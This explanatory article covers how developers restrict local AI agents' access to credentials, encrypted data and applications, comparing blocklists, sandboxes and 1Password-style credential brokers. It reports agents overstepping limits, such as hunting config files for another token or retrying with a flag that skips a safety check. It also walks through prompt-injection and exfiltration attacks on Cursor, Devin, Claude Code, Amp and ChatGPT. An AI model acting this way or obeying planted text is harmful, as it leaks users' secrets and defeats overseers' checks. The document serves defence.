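# Restricting what an AI agent on your computer can access: password managers, encrypted data and other applications

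## What an AI agent on your computer can reach

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like run a command, open a web page or send a message. A local agent's tools work on the user's own computer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both aimed first at programmers, are local agents. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, is another. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as running on its owner's machine and acting on its own initiative.

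An AI agent on your computer starts with most of the access of the person who launched it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the shell (the interface where a user runs programs by typing commands), files, the browser, stored credentials and messaging applications. Developers and operating system makers restrict some of this access, chiefly to stored passwords, encrypted data and control of certain running programs. They disagree on how much to restrict and how, and much of the disagreement stems from how these agents work.

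### The tool-call loop

The model has no direct access to the computer. It takes in text and images and outputs text. The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out the actions specified in that text and can also block them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's harness in detail, and the others work in much the same way.

When a user types "tidy my Downloads folder", the harness puts that request into a prompt, along with a list of the available tools and a few facts about the computer, and sends it to the model. The model can reply with a final message or with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run `ls ~/Downloads`". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt to the model. The model can then use the file names in its next requests, such as making a folder called Invoices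 and moving eleven PDFs into it. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message to the user with no tool call.

Every action starts at the harness, so a developer can give the harness a deny list (files, applications, sites or commands that the agent may not use) and have it reject any call that matches. But one permitted command can start a program that does many other things the harness can't monitor. The restrictions may also cover only some tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, a set of limits on a process that the operating system enforces, applies only to Codex's own shell tool; tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Harnesses also have bugs. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone. They also point out that every component of such an agent runs with the same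 privileges, so a fault in any one of them carries the user's full authority.

The loop also sends data off the machine. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the prompt, and Codex sends the conversation so far with each new request. Even with no attacker involved, an agent that opens a file containing a password sends the password to whatever server runs the model, and sends it again with the next request.

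### Three routes into the computer

Tool calls reach the computer through shell commands and files, the browser, or control of the screen and keyboard. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents in nearly the same way, into coding, web and computer-use agents, though one product often does the work of all three. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, the company's model Claude first tries a connector, a direct link to an online service such as Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries the browser next and the screen last, because working through the screen is slow and error-prone.

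The shell gives the widest access of the three. An agent with an unrestricted shell can run any program the user can run, including scripts it has just written.

An agent in the user's everyday browser can also use the user's sessions. A session is the state of being signed in, and it lets a program act on an account without the password. The agent could, for example, send mail from the user's account without ever seeing the password.

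An agent with screen control takes screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes, so it can operate applications that it has no other way to control. Anthropic says that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications, and that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the applications the user has approved, including other people's private information.

Restricting one of these routes does little if another leads to the same data or application. An agent with shell access can open the folder where the browser keeps its data. An agent that controls the screen can get shell access by opening a terminal window and typing in it, which is presumably why Anthropic lets screen control click in terminals but not type in them. A click on a link in an approved mail application can still open Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome.

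### Ambient authority

To tidy a Downloads folder, an agent only needs to list the folder's contents, create subfolders and move files within it. The process that does this work can do far more, although nobody decided that it should.

The name for this is ambient authority: the permissions that a program has merely because it runs under the user's account. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and offer the picture of a world with doors but no keys. A person walks up to a door, and it opens if that person is on the right side of the rules. Unix files work this way. A program that wants to open a file names the file and presents no credential; the system checks whose account the program runs under, and the request succeeds or fails. So the process that is moving invoices about could also, with no further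 grant from anyone:

- read the user's documents, photographs and saved mail;
- read the configuration files where programmers keep access keys, such as `.env` and `.aws/credentials`;
- open an encrypted drive that the user has unlocked;
- start other programs, and send what it finds over the network;
- edit the file that runs whenever the user opens a new terminal.

macOS adds checks of its own on some of these places, but the starting point is access to nearly everything.

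A text editor has the same access, but its code fixes what it will do, while an agent's next command depends on the text it has just read. On iOS and Android, an app declares the permissions it wants, and the user grants them before the app can use the camera or the contacts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for agents and their skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Under this proposal, a skill that fetches the weather should have no access to private email. Many current skills have no such limit. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a skill in many of the common frameworks inherits every privilege of the program that hosts it, including cloud credentials, and the registries that distribute skills do not systematically check how skills handle those credentials.

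### The three things withheld

A credential store is software that keeps secrets, which are passwords, keys, tokens or codes that prove identity to a service. Examples include password managers, the macOS Keychain and a browser's saved passwords. Unlike an ordinary file, a copied secret can give someone access to the user's accounts at a bank or employer, from any computer, until somebody changes it.

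Encryption protects data from an agent only while the storage is locked, when the agent can read nothing but scrambled bytes, whatever its permissions. Once the user unlocks the storage, the system keeps the key in memory and decrypts the data for any permitted program, including an agent that starts hours later.

An agent that can control a running application can reach data through it that the agent couldn't open directly. If a password manager is unlocked, for example, the agent can click on its entries and see them, even if file permissions block the agent from reading the manager's files.

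### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Files from strangers end up in the Downloads folder. Someone might have added a line to a PDF there, in white text on a white page, telling AI assistants to find the user's access keys and post them to a certain address. Text like this in a page, file or message is called prompt injection when the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers fixed that by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Prompt injection is harder to fix because a language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the stranger's PDF as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

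The planted text also doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, but mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

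Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In a test that Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run and published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with an automatic check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so the test shows little about an attacker who adapts to the model he is attacking. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

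This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that turned customers' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

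Every part of this worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two parties and could not indicate whose it was using for which job. It was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that somebody else leads it to use on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to hand over the right to write to the file along with the file's name, so a customer without that right could not get the compiler to write to it.

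A local agent that obeys instructions planted in a PDF is in the same position as the compiler in the classic confused deputy problem, except that it can misuse the user's whole account rather than one directory. The classic problem had a fix, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. The rule is sound but hard to follow on a personal computer. An agent that opened a stranger's PDF while tidying a folder would lose all its access, because the stranger has none, and couldn't finish the task.

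### Three ways harm arises

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, separates accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection, which worries him more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has a longer list of causes, with examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. Three cases matter for judging restrictions.

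Sometimes the agent makes a mistake. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it issued a command to delete them from the shared server as well, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. A restriction usually works well in such cases, because the command fails and the misunderstanding is discovered.

In another, an outsider misleads the agent, usually by prompt injection. The harm then depends on what the agent could reach when it read the planted text, since the outsider will have chosen the most valuable thing available.

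In the remaining case, the agent pursues its task past a limit it knows about. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs pass to one another) for another token that might work. In another, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent retried with the option that skips the check. Anthropic calls this overeagerness, because the agent is trying to help and treats the obstacle as part of the problem to solve. A model with a goal of its own would also belong here, though Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it tests for such models and did not see them in practice. A restriction has to withstand the same behaviour from both, because either would look for a way round it. This is the hardest case, and it gets harder as agents become more capable.

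### Four views on what to withhold

One view is to forbid some access outright, whatever the user's request, much as Cowork blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications by default.

Another option is a credential broker, a separate program that holds the password and signs in on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use the login without seeing the password.

A third view is that the problem is the account, and that the agent should have its own account or machine containing only what the job needs. This reduces the agent's ambient authority, but only over what the user leaves out. Anthropic says of Cowork's isolated environment that isolation does not change what Claude can do through access the user has already granted.

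The last view is that the agent should have broad access and the user should approve its actions through permission prompts. This depends on users reading the prompts, and Claude Code users approve 97% of them.

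## The case for forbidding some access outright

A built-in ban works even when nobody reads the permission prompts, because the software refuses every attempt.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack on Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, among its eleven case studies. The attacker put instructions in a ticket on Jira, a website where programmers track their work. Cursor read the ticket and sent out secrets from the code project, or even the user's keys for Amazon's cloud service. The attack worked only if the developer had switched off approvals, and small changes of wording got past the model's refusals. A rule forbidding any tool to open the key file would still have stopped the theft of the keys.

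### Least privilege

The idea behind forbidding some access outright is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight principles for designing protection into computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) teaches them to security students from the original text.

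The main reason to forbid some access outright is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. With a local agent, nobody has to predict what will go wrong. An agent that cannot open the password manager while it tidies a Downloads folder cannot leak the passwords, whether it misreads the request, obeys a planted instruction or looks for a login to finish the job.

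Governments and companies have largely accepted the principle of least privilege for agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agent risks that followed a conference in Singapore, call it one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, though not yet an enforceable regulation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells organisations that deploy agents not to let them use administrator privileges. Bengio and colleagues also cite OpenAI's guidance on governing agents, under which agents should never take some actions and should take others only with a person's explicit approval. Least privilege alone would let an agent have any permission its current job required, so the case for a permanent ban needs a further argument.

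### Harm that nobody can undo

Nobody can take back a copied password the way they can restore a deleted folder from a backup. The owner can only replace the password, and has to learn of the theft first. In the meantime, the thief can use one secret to get others. With the password to an email account, he can ask other services to send him reset links. A key to a company's cloud storage may open files that contain more keys, and the master password of a password manager opens everything in it.

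The case for banning an agent from a password manager rests on what a thief could take before the user changes the passwords, and on how seldom an agent needs to read the whole collection. The time saved on cleaning up after a theft is not enough to justify the ban. Suppose a user with 150 logins signs in by hand five times a day because the agent may not. At a minute each, that takes about 30 hours a year. Replacing all 150 passwords after a theft, at five minutes each, takes 12.5 hours.

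A developer could instead let the agent read secrets but stop it from sending them anywhere. This is hard because an agent can send data in many ways. In another case study that Christodorescu and colleagues collected, planted text led the programming agent Devin to send out secrets through shell commands, web addresses it opened and images it displayed.

Claude Code had a narrower gap. Anthropic required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but allowed `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions in a code file told the agent to read a key from a `.env` file and pass it to `ping` as part of a computer's name. Looking up that name sent the key to the attacker's server. A developer can block access to the file with one rule instead of trying to anticipate every command that could leak its contents. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend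 such a rule for Devin, which would bar it from reading sensitive environment files unless the current task specifically requires it.

### What the products forbid

In practice, developers mix bans with approvals. Anthropic's screen control requires the user to approve each application, and it also has a blocklist. The software denies every request to use an application the user has put on the list.

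The level of control also depends on the type of application. In the command-line version of Claude Code, browsers and trading platforms are "view-only", while terminals and code editors are "click-only", according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Claude gets full control of any other application the user approves. Panaversity's teaching guide *Computer Use* defines view-only as only seeing the application in screenshots, and click-only as allowing clicking and scrolling but no typing or keyboard shortcuts.

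OpenAI's Codex also asks for the user's approval before it uses each application, but OpenAI's *Computer Use* lists four bans that apply even if the user approves. OpenAI kept these bans in June 2026, after the feature had spread from macOS to Windows 11, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now operate your Windows PC autonomously*.

UiPath, which sells office automation software, lets users of its desktop agent, Delegate, decide more of what to block. Its *Security settings reference* describes blocklists for applications, websites and commands. Users can block a whole category of websites with one click. In UiPath's example, choosing Banking added 54 sites to the blocklist.

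ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* lists limits that keep the agent inside the browser.

| Product | Limits that apply from the start | Limits the user can add | Password managers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Cowork | No use of investment, trading or cryptocurrency applications | Blocklist for any application | Left to the user | Anthropic, November 2026 |
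| Claude Code, command line | View-only for browsers and trading platforms; click-only for terminals and code editors | Refusal when Claude asks; no blocklist yet | Left to the user | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Codex | No terminals, no control of Codex itself, no administrator login, no approval of security or privacy prompts | Refusal when Codex asks | Left to the user | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| UiPath Delegate | No application named; approval needed for files that usually hold secrets and keys | Blocklists for applications, websites and commands | Left to the user, with a one-click category for websites | UiPath, August 2026 |
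| ChatGPT Atlas | No other applications, no file system, no running code, downloading files or installing extensions | Logged-out mode, without the user's sessions | No access to the browser's saved passwords in an earlier version; not mentioned in this one | OpenAI, June 2026 |

Anthropic's two descriptions of access to trading applications do not match. It says they are blocked by default in Cowork but view-only in the command-line version, although it also says that the desktop and command-line versions share the same engine. The block may come first, with view-only access applying if the user lifts it, but Anthropic does not say so.

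Under either description, Claude cannot place a trade by clicking in the brokerage application. The descriptions differ on whether Claude can see the account, and a screenshot of it shows the balance and holdings. A Cowork user who wants to keep those private can add the application to the blocklist. A command-line user can refuse when Claude asks for access to the application, and Claude Code hides other applications while Claude works.

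The view-only rule for browsers covers only control through the screen, so Claude can still operate Chrome through a browser extension with its own permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings for the extension. Claude can ask before each action, or it can keep working while an automatic check reviews each action for safety. With the third setting, "Skip all approvals", Claude does not ask and there is no automatic check.

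None of these developers documents a default block on password manager applications. This is odd, since a password manager may well hold the password to the brokerage account that Anthropic tries to protect. Under Anthropic's levels, a password manager falls into "everything else", so Claude would have full control of it once the user approved it. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep sensitive applications closed and to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they are present to approve each step. UiPath recommends blocking password manager websites but leaves the choice to the user. It also tells developers of Delegate add-ons that blocked sites are "hardcoded for safety", so there may be a built-in list, but UiPath does not name the sites.

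Atlas came closest to a default ban on stored passwords. An earlier version of its help page, which Willison quoted, stated that the agent could not "access saved passwords, or use autofill data". By June 2026 the page no longer included that statement, though it still listed the limits on files and other applications. OpenAI may have kept the restriction and only shortened the text. Whether the restriction still applies matters because, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* explains, the agent can work in accounts where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI invites new users to import saved passwords from their old browser. The passwords and the agent are then in the same application, and only OpenAI's own code can keep the agent from accessing them.

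Blocklists have a more general weakness, which Saltzer and Schroeder identified in 1975. If the designer forgets to list something, the program can access it, perhaps without anyone noticing. A blocklist may omit a password manager released last month or a spreadsheet called "logins". Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser, is to start from no access and list what is allowed. If something is left off that list, a program fails to work and somebody reports it.

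UiPath applies the safer principle to shell commands when its sandbox is on, letting them reach only the folders on a list. Requiring the user to approve each application also follows this principle, as long as the user does not approve everything. A built-in ban works best as an addition to such a system, covering the few things that a hurried user should not be able to approve.

### Terminals, the agent's own window and security prompts

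A ban on terminals protects more than a ban on a single application, such as a banking app, because an agent that can type into a terminal may be able to get round every other restriction. OpenAI keeps Codex out of terminal applications and its own window for this reason, saying that automating them "could bypass Codex security policies".

Codex's sandbox covers only commands run through Codex's own shell tool. If Codex typed a command into the user's terminal window instead, the command would run with the user's full permissions, and the harness would register only clicks and keystrokes.

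Users approve the agent's requests in its own window, where they also manage the list of applications that Codex may always use. An agent that could operate this window could approve its own requests. The operating system's security prompts raise the same problem. macOS asks the user to decide whether a program may record the screen or control other applications. An agent that could press Allow could grant itself these permissions, and with an administrator's password it could change settings for the whole computer.

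Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception is enough to open it. They give bank deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples. A permission prompt works the same way, with the agent's request as one key and the user's click as the other. If the agent can supply the click, this protection is lost, because an attacker only has to deceive the agent.

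Christodorescu and colleagues describe attacks of both sorts. In one, called AI ClickFix, a web page contained instructions for an agent to click a button, which secretly copied a harmful command to the clipboard, and then to open a terminal and paste the command. In the other, planted text led Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, to edit its own settings file. The edit could add commands to the list that ran without approval, or add a server that the attacker controlled. Amp could do this without operating its own window, so a ban on operating the window has to cover the settings file as well. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person's approval for any change.

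Developers disagree about how strict to be. OpenAI forbids Codex from using screen control on terminals. Anthropic lets the user approve terminals, with a warning that this is "equivalent to shell access", even though Claude may only click in them. The warning may be accurate despite that limit, because ClickFix attacks work by pasting, and a terminal usually has a Paste command in its menu. Anthropic also warns that System Settings can change the system's settings, but it gives Claude full control of the application once the user approves it. By OpenAI's reasoning, System Settings should be forbidden too. UiPath is the most permissive, since Delegate's users can add terminals, as a category, to the applications that it operates without asking.

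Anthropic protects the window where Claude Code runs by leaving it out of screenshots, so prompts shown there cannot feed back into the model. Pressing Escape anywhere stops Claude, and the software intercepts the key press so that planted instructions cannot use it to close a dialog box.

OpenAI makes one exception to its caution about logins. If the user turns on "locked use", Codex can unlock a Mac's screen to do a task the user starts from another device. Codex's software checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted task, covers every display while the Mac is unlocked, and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or pointer. Locked use is still risky, but much less so than giving the model a password it could type anywhere.

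### Teaching the model and blocking the action

Developers can also restrict an agent by training the model to refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces. The company warns that these limits "aren't absolute" and tells users not to treat them as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications.

The harness enforces a blocklist by comparing an application's name with a list, which gives the same answer every time. Whether Claude declines to enter a card number depends on how the model judges the text and images it sees, and an attacker may have written some of that text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something only makes the action unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the context. Even if a model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the cases where it doesn't.

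Many agents keep their security rules in text files that the harness adds to the prompt. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats these rules as suggestions, because text that the model reads later can override them. The researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents. One attack was a message asking the agent to collect credentials stored on the computer. It worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and failed against the other three agents, which ran with one.

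To see whether the choice of model mattered, the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw, one of those three agents, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Both models carried out most of the attacks without objecting, though the researchers had to reword some requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore treats the model as untrusted and requires limits that hold even when an attacker controls its output. It also argues that these limits should be on by default, since the average user cannot be expected to know which settings are safe.

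Training still covers cases that a blocklist cannot. A harness can block a banking application by name, but it has no simple way to recognize a card number field in an ordinary application, whereas a model often can. Anthropic trains Claude not to trade and also blocks trading applications. For passwords, users who want a firm limit have to set it themselves.

### An agent has no fixed program

Least privilege works only if somebody knows what the job requires, and Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone does for an agent. A phone app's developer builds it for certain tasks and can work out from them which permissions it needs, and others can check those permissions against the code. An agent has no such program because it puts together a new series of actions for each request. The only person who could write its rules is the user, who may know nothing about security.

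One example is a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing code, saying that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, not to access anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The permissions should change, but the agent has already read text from the website, some of which may come from an attacker. Basing the new permissions on everything the agent has read could let the attacker influence them. Starting over is safer, but the agent loses what it has learned.

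This is a good argument against fixing an agent's exact minimum access in advance, but a much weaker one against a short list of permanent bans. A developer can see, without knowing what every task requires, that neither the comment nor the summary requires reading the user's passwords, approving a security prompt or changing the agent's own settings. Almost nothing else a user is likely to ask for requires these either. A permanent ban sets an upper limit on access, and the software can still look for a tighter limit for each task.

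Christodorescu and colleagues call least-privilege access control a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection. They cite Progent, a system in which people write rules about which tool calls an agent may make and under what conditions. In one reported result, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agent stayed useful. Progent can also have a language model write the rules for each task, which saves work, but the rules are then only as reliable as that model. This is a reason to keep the most important rules fixed.

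A fixed ban will sometimes block a task the user may want help with, such as moving from one password manager to another or setting up a new computer, which involves approving many security prompts. The user then has to do those steps by hand, which seems acceptable for rare jobs. Signing in to websites is common, however, and an agent that can never use a password cannot do much of what people want from it. But the agent can use a password without seeing it. When it books a train ticket, for example, a credential broker can enter the password on the railway's website.

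## The case for letting the agent log in without seeing the password

If an agent can never sign in, the user has to stay at the computer and type a password at every login page, even to pay a bill or check on an order. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes the user's options as giving the agent the password or stopping to do the task themselves. Cohen and Culea are right that neither is necessary, though they work for 1Password and so have a password manager to sell.

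A credential broker can fill in the login form so that the agent doesn't see the password. How much this helps depends on how much more harm an agent can do with a password than with a logged-in session.

### Holding a password and holding a session

A copied password works from any computer until the owner changes it, and a password typed into the chat can stay in the saved conversation long after the task ends.

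Thieves may use a stolen secret within a minute or wait weeks. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University put decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 software packages on public download sites, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 packages, automated scanners used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute. The OpenAI keys were tested briefly and then left alone for weeks, until somebody emptied the account in under a day. The researchers suspect that thieves were reselling keys they had tested. A public download site is about the worst place to leave a key, so a password in a chat log is unlikely to be stolen in seconds, but a thief could still use it weeks after the task that exposed it.

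A session is more limited. It covers one website, or a group of linked ones, and ends when the user signs out or the site's time limit expires. The site usually recognizes it by a session cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends back with each request to show that the user has signed in.

A logged-in session can be nearly as useful as the password while it lasts. In September 2023, an intruder got into 1Password's own account at Okta, a company that manages employee logins, without using a password. Computer Weekly's *1Password caught up in Okta support breach* traces this to an employee who had sent Okta's support desk a recording of browser traffic that included session cookies. The intruder used those cookies to change a login setting and request a report on administrators. 1Password found out because Okta's system emailed the employee about the report. 1Password said it found no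 compromise of user data.

An agent that can read the browser's files may be able to copy a login session, depending on how well the operating system protects those files. An agent that only clicks and types in the browser can use the session but usually has no copy to leak.

### How 1Password signs Claude in

1Password launched its integration with Claude on 16 July 2026. It runs only on Macs and needs both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paid plans. The most detailed description of its security comes from 1Password, so the protections below are the company's claims about its own product.

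The user first connects the Claude and 1Password desktop apps, which they only have to do once. 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature, a cryptographic seal that shows who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. 1Password rejects requests unless the signature is valid, the app is on its list of partners, and the publisher is Anthropic. Each time Claude starts a new task, its app registers the task with 1Password and receives new cryptographic keys. The app must prove it has those keys with every later request for that task, so one task cannot use a login that the user approved for another.

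When Claude reaches a login page, it sends 1Password a request that describes the task, such as signing in to a certain site, and can include a short reason. Because an attacker may have influenced this text through something Claude read, 1Password uses the request only to look for matching logins and displays it as plain text.

The 1Password app then shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why. The user can approve the request, pick a different login, add more logins or refuse. They confirm the choice with a fingerprint. Claude receives the saved login's title, username or email address, and associated websites, but not the password.

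After approval, the desktop app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk. The extension fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved with it. If Claude mistakes a fake copy of the bank's page for the real one, the extension leaves the form empty because the address doesn't match.

The password has to appear briefly in the page, where Claude could otherwise read it. Claude therefore stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. The pause seems to depend on both Anthropic's and 1Password's software, but not on a decision by the model.

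The extension also has an Agentic Mode, which locks down the rest of the vault (1Password's name for a user's collection of secrets). While Claude controls a browser tab, the extension removes its own suggestions, prompts and notifications from the page, so Claude can't click on them to reach other logins. Cohen and Culea say Agentic Mode also supports some other agents and works for users who never set up the Claude integration.

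Access ends when Claude reports that the task is done or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. 1Password says a person approves "every credential release", which seems to mean each release to a task rather than each time the password is entered in a form. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude can work across several sites within one task without asking for logins again.

Ending this access also doesn't sign the user out of the website. 1Password discards its temporary copy of the password, but the session lasts as long as the site allows. If the browser is still signed in when Claude returns the next day, Claude doesn't need 1Password.

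According to 1Password's setup guide, the integration doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and may not work on sites with a "Sign in with Google" button. It also can't fill in payment cards.

### The version for other agents

1Password released an earlier version of this idea in 2025. One of the company's principles then, set out in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, was never to let a raw credential enter the model's context, which is the text the model works from. On 22 October 2026, it announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the approach to assistants from several companies.

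The agent identifies itself to 1Password with a unique digital key, and the user approves the login on a trusted device, according to TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*. The Claude integration instead checks the signature of an app on the user's Mac. That check wouldn't work for an agent that runs only on the web or a phone, which is presumably why the newer product uses a key.

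The next steps are much the same as with Claude. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and can choose between several accounts at the same site. 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code, then removes them once the site accepts the login so that the agent can't read them back. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) cites 1Password's own FAQ for the removal. The agent gets access only to the approved logins, not the rest of the vault, and only for that session.

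Agents differ in how often they need the user's approval, as Mynavi News also reports. This matters because frequent approval is one of the main protections in the Claude version. Agents may also differ in what they see. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred* reports that agents never receive the username, whereas Claude does.

Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot were due to get the feature first. TechRadar lists Anthropic's Claude Duet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Dots as coming soon. The feature is free for individual and family accounts, but it isn't yet available for accounts on 1Password's European or Canadian sites.

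### Keys that never enter the sandbox

Programming agents often need API keys rather than website passwords. A program sends an API key with each request to an online service, which uses the key to identify the account and bill it. There is no login page for a password manager to fill in, so developers put the broker in the path of the network traffic instead.

This broker is a proxy, a program that relays requests, and runs outside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic recommends this design in its guide to deploying agents securely. The agent sends a request without a key, the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, and the agent receives the answer. The proxy can also block requests to any address that isn't on an approved list and log every request.

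Docker Sandboxes lets an agent use an API key without seeing it. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the key normally stays in the real computer's credential store, and the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request to OpenAI, for example, a proxy recognizes the address and inserts the user's OpenAI key in the part of the request reserved for credentials. A developer who tested this for DZone found no API keys inside the sandbox, although the agent could still make authenticated requests.

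LangChain and NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes similar proxies. A flaw in the sandboxes of another provider, Daytona, shows why the key should stay outside. When a user signed in to a sandbox with Daytona's tools, a process inside the sandbox held the credential in memory. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that the standard setup also gave anyone with a shell there full administrator rights without a password. They could then read the credential and impersonate the account that had started the sandbox. Daytona fixed the problem on the day a researcher reported it.

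Most requests travel over HTTPS, which encrypts them between the program and the service, so a proxy in between can't add a key. Anthropic describes two solutions. The developer can make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, which lets the proxy decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt it again. Or the agent can use a special tool that passes its instructions to a program outside the sandbox, which then contacts the service with the key. This avoids decrypting requests, but somebody has to write a tool for each service.

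Where the proxy puts the key also matters. For services that don't fit the usual pattern, Docker has an experimental option that makes the proxy replace the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to an approved site. If that site lets users post text, an agent might be able to post the placeholder as a comment and then read back the real key. Where possible, Docker recommends the standard method, which writes the key only into the credentials part of the request.

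Some keys never have to leave the user's computer. Programmers often sign in to servers with an SSH key, which proves their identity by producing a digital signature. In Docker's design, the agent can request signatures made with the key on the user's computer but can't read or copy the key. Passkeys also work by signature, so a broker could in principle let an agent sign in to websites the same way.

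### An agent that pays a bill

Suppose a user asks Claude to pay this month's electricity bill. Claude opens the supplier's login page, and 1Password shows the user that Claude has requested the login for the electricity account. The user touches the fingerprint sensor, 1Password signs in, and Claude finds a bill for $84. The supplier has the user's bank details on file, so Claude only has to click Pay. If the site required a card number, the user would have to enter it by hand.

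The password never enters the prompt. But the user approved only a login, and 1Password's approval doesn't limit what Claude does on the site afterwards, including making an $84 payment.

| What could go wrong | Does the broker prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The password ends up in the conversation or on the model's server | Yes |
| Planted text gets Claude to send the password to a stranger | Yes, since Claude doesn't have it |
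| Somebody uses a copy made during the task to sign in next month | Yes |
| Claude enters the password on a fake copy of the supplier's site | Yes, if the address doesn't match the saved one |
| Claude pays the wrong amount, or pays twice | No |
| Claude reads old bills, the home address or the bank details shown on the site | No |
| Claude changes the payment method or the account's email address | No, though the site may have its own checks |
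| Claude returns later while the browser is still signed in | No |

The email address is the most serious of these. If planted text leads Claude to change it to the attacker's address, the attacker can request a password reset link from the supplier and take over the account without ever having the old password. A site can prevent this by requiring the current password before it changes the address, but only if the broker doesn't fill it in again.

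1Password lists the agent's actions within a signed-in session among the risks it accepts, and leaves them to the agent developer's safeguards. Engadget warns that an agent could order the wrong product or book the wrong holiday with no option to cancel.
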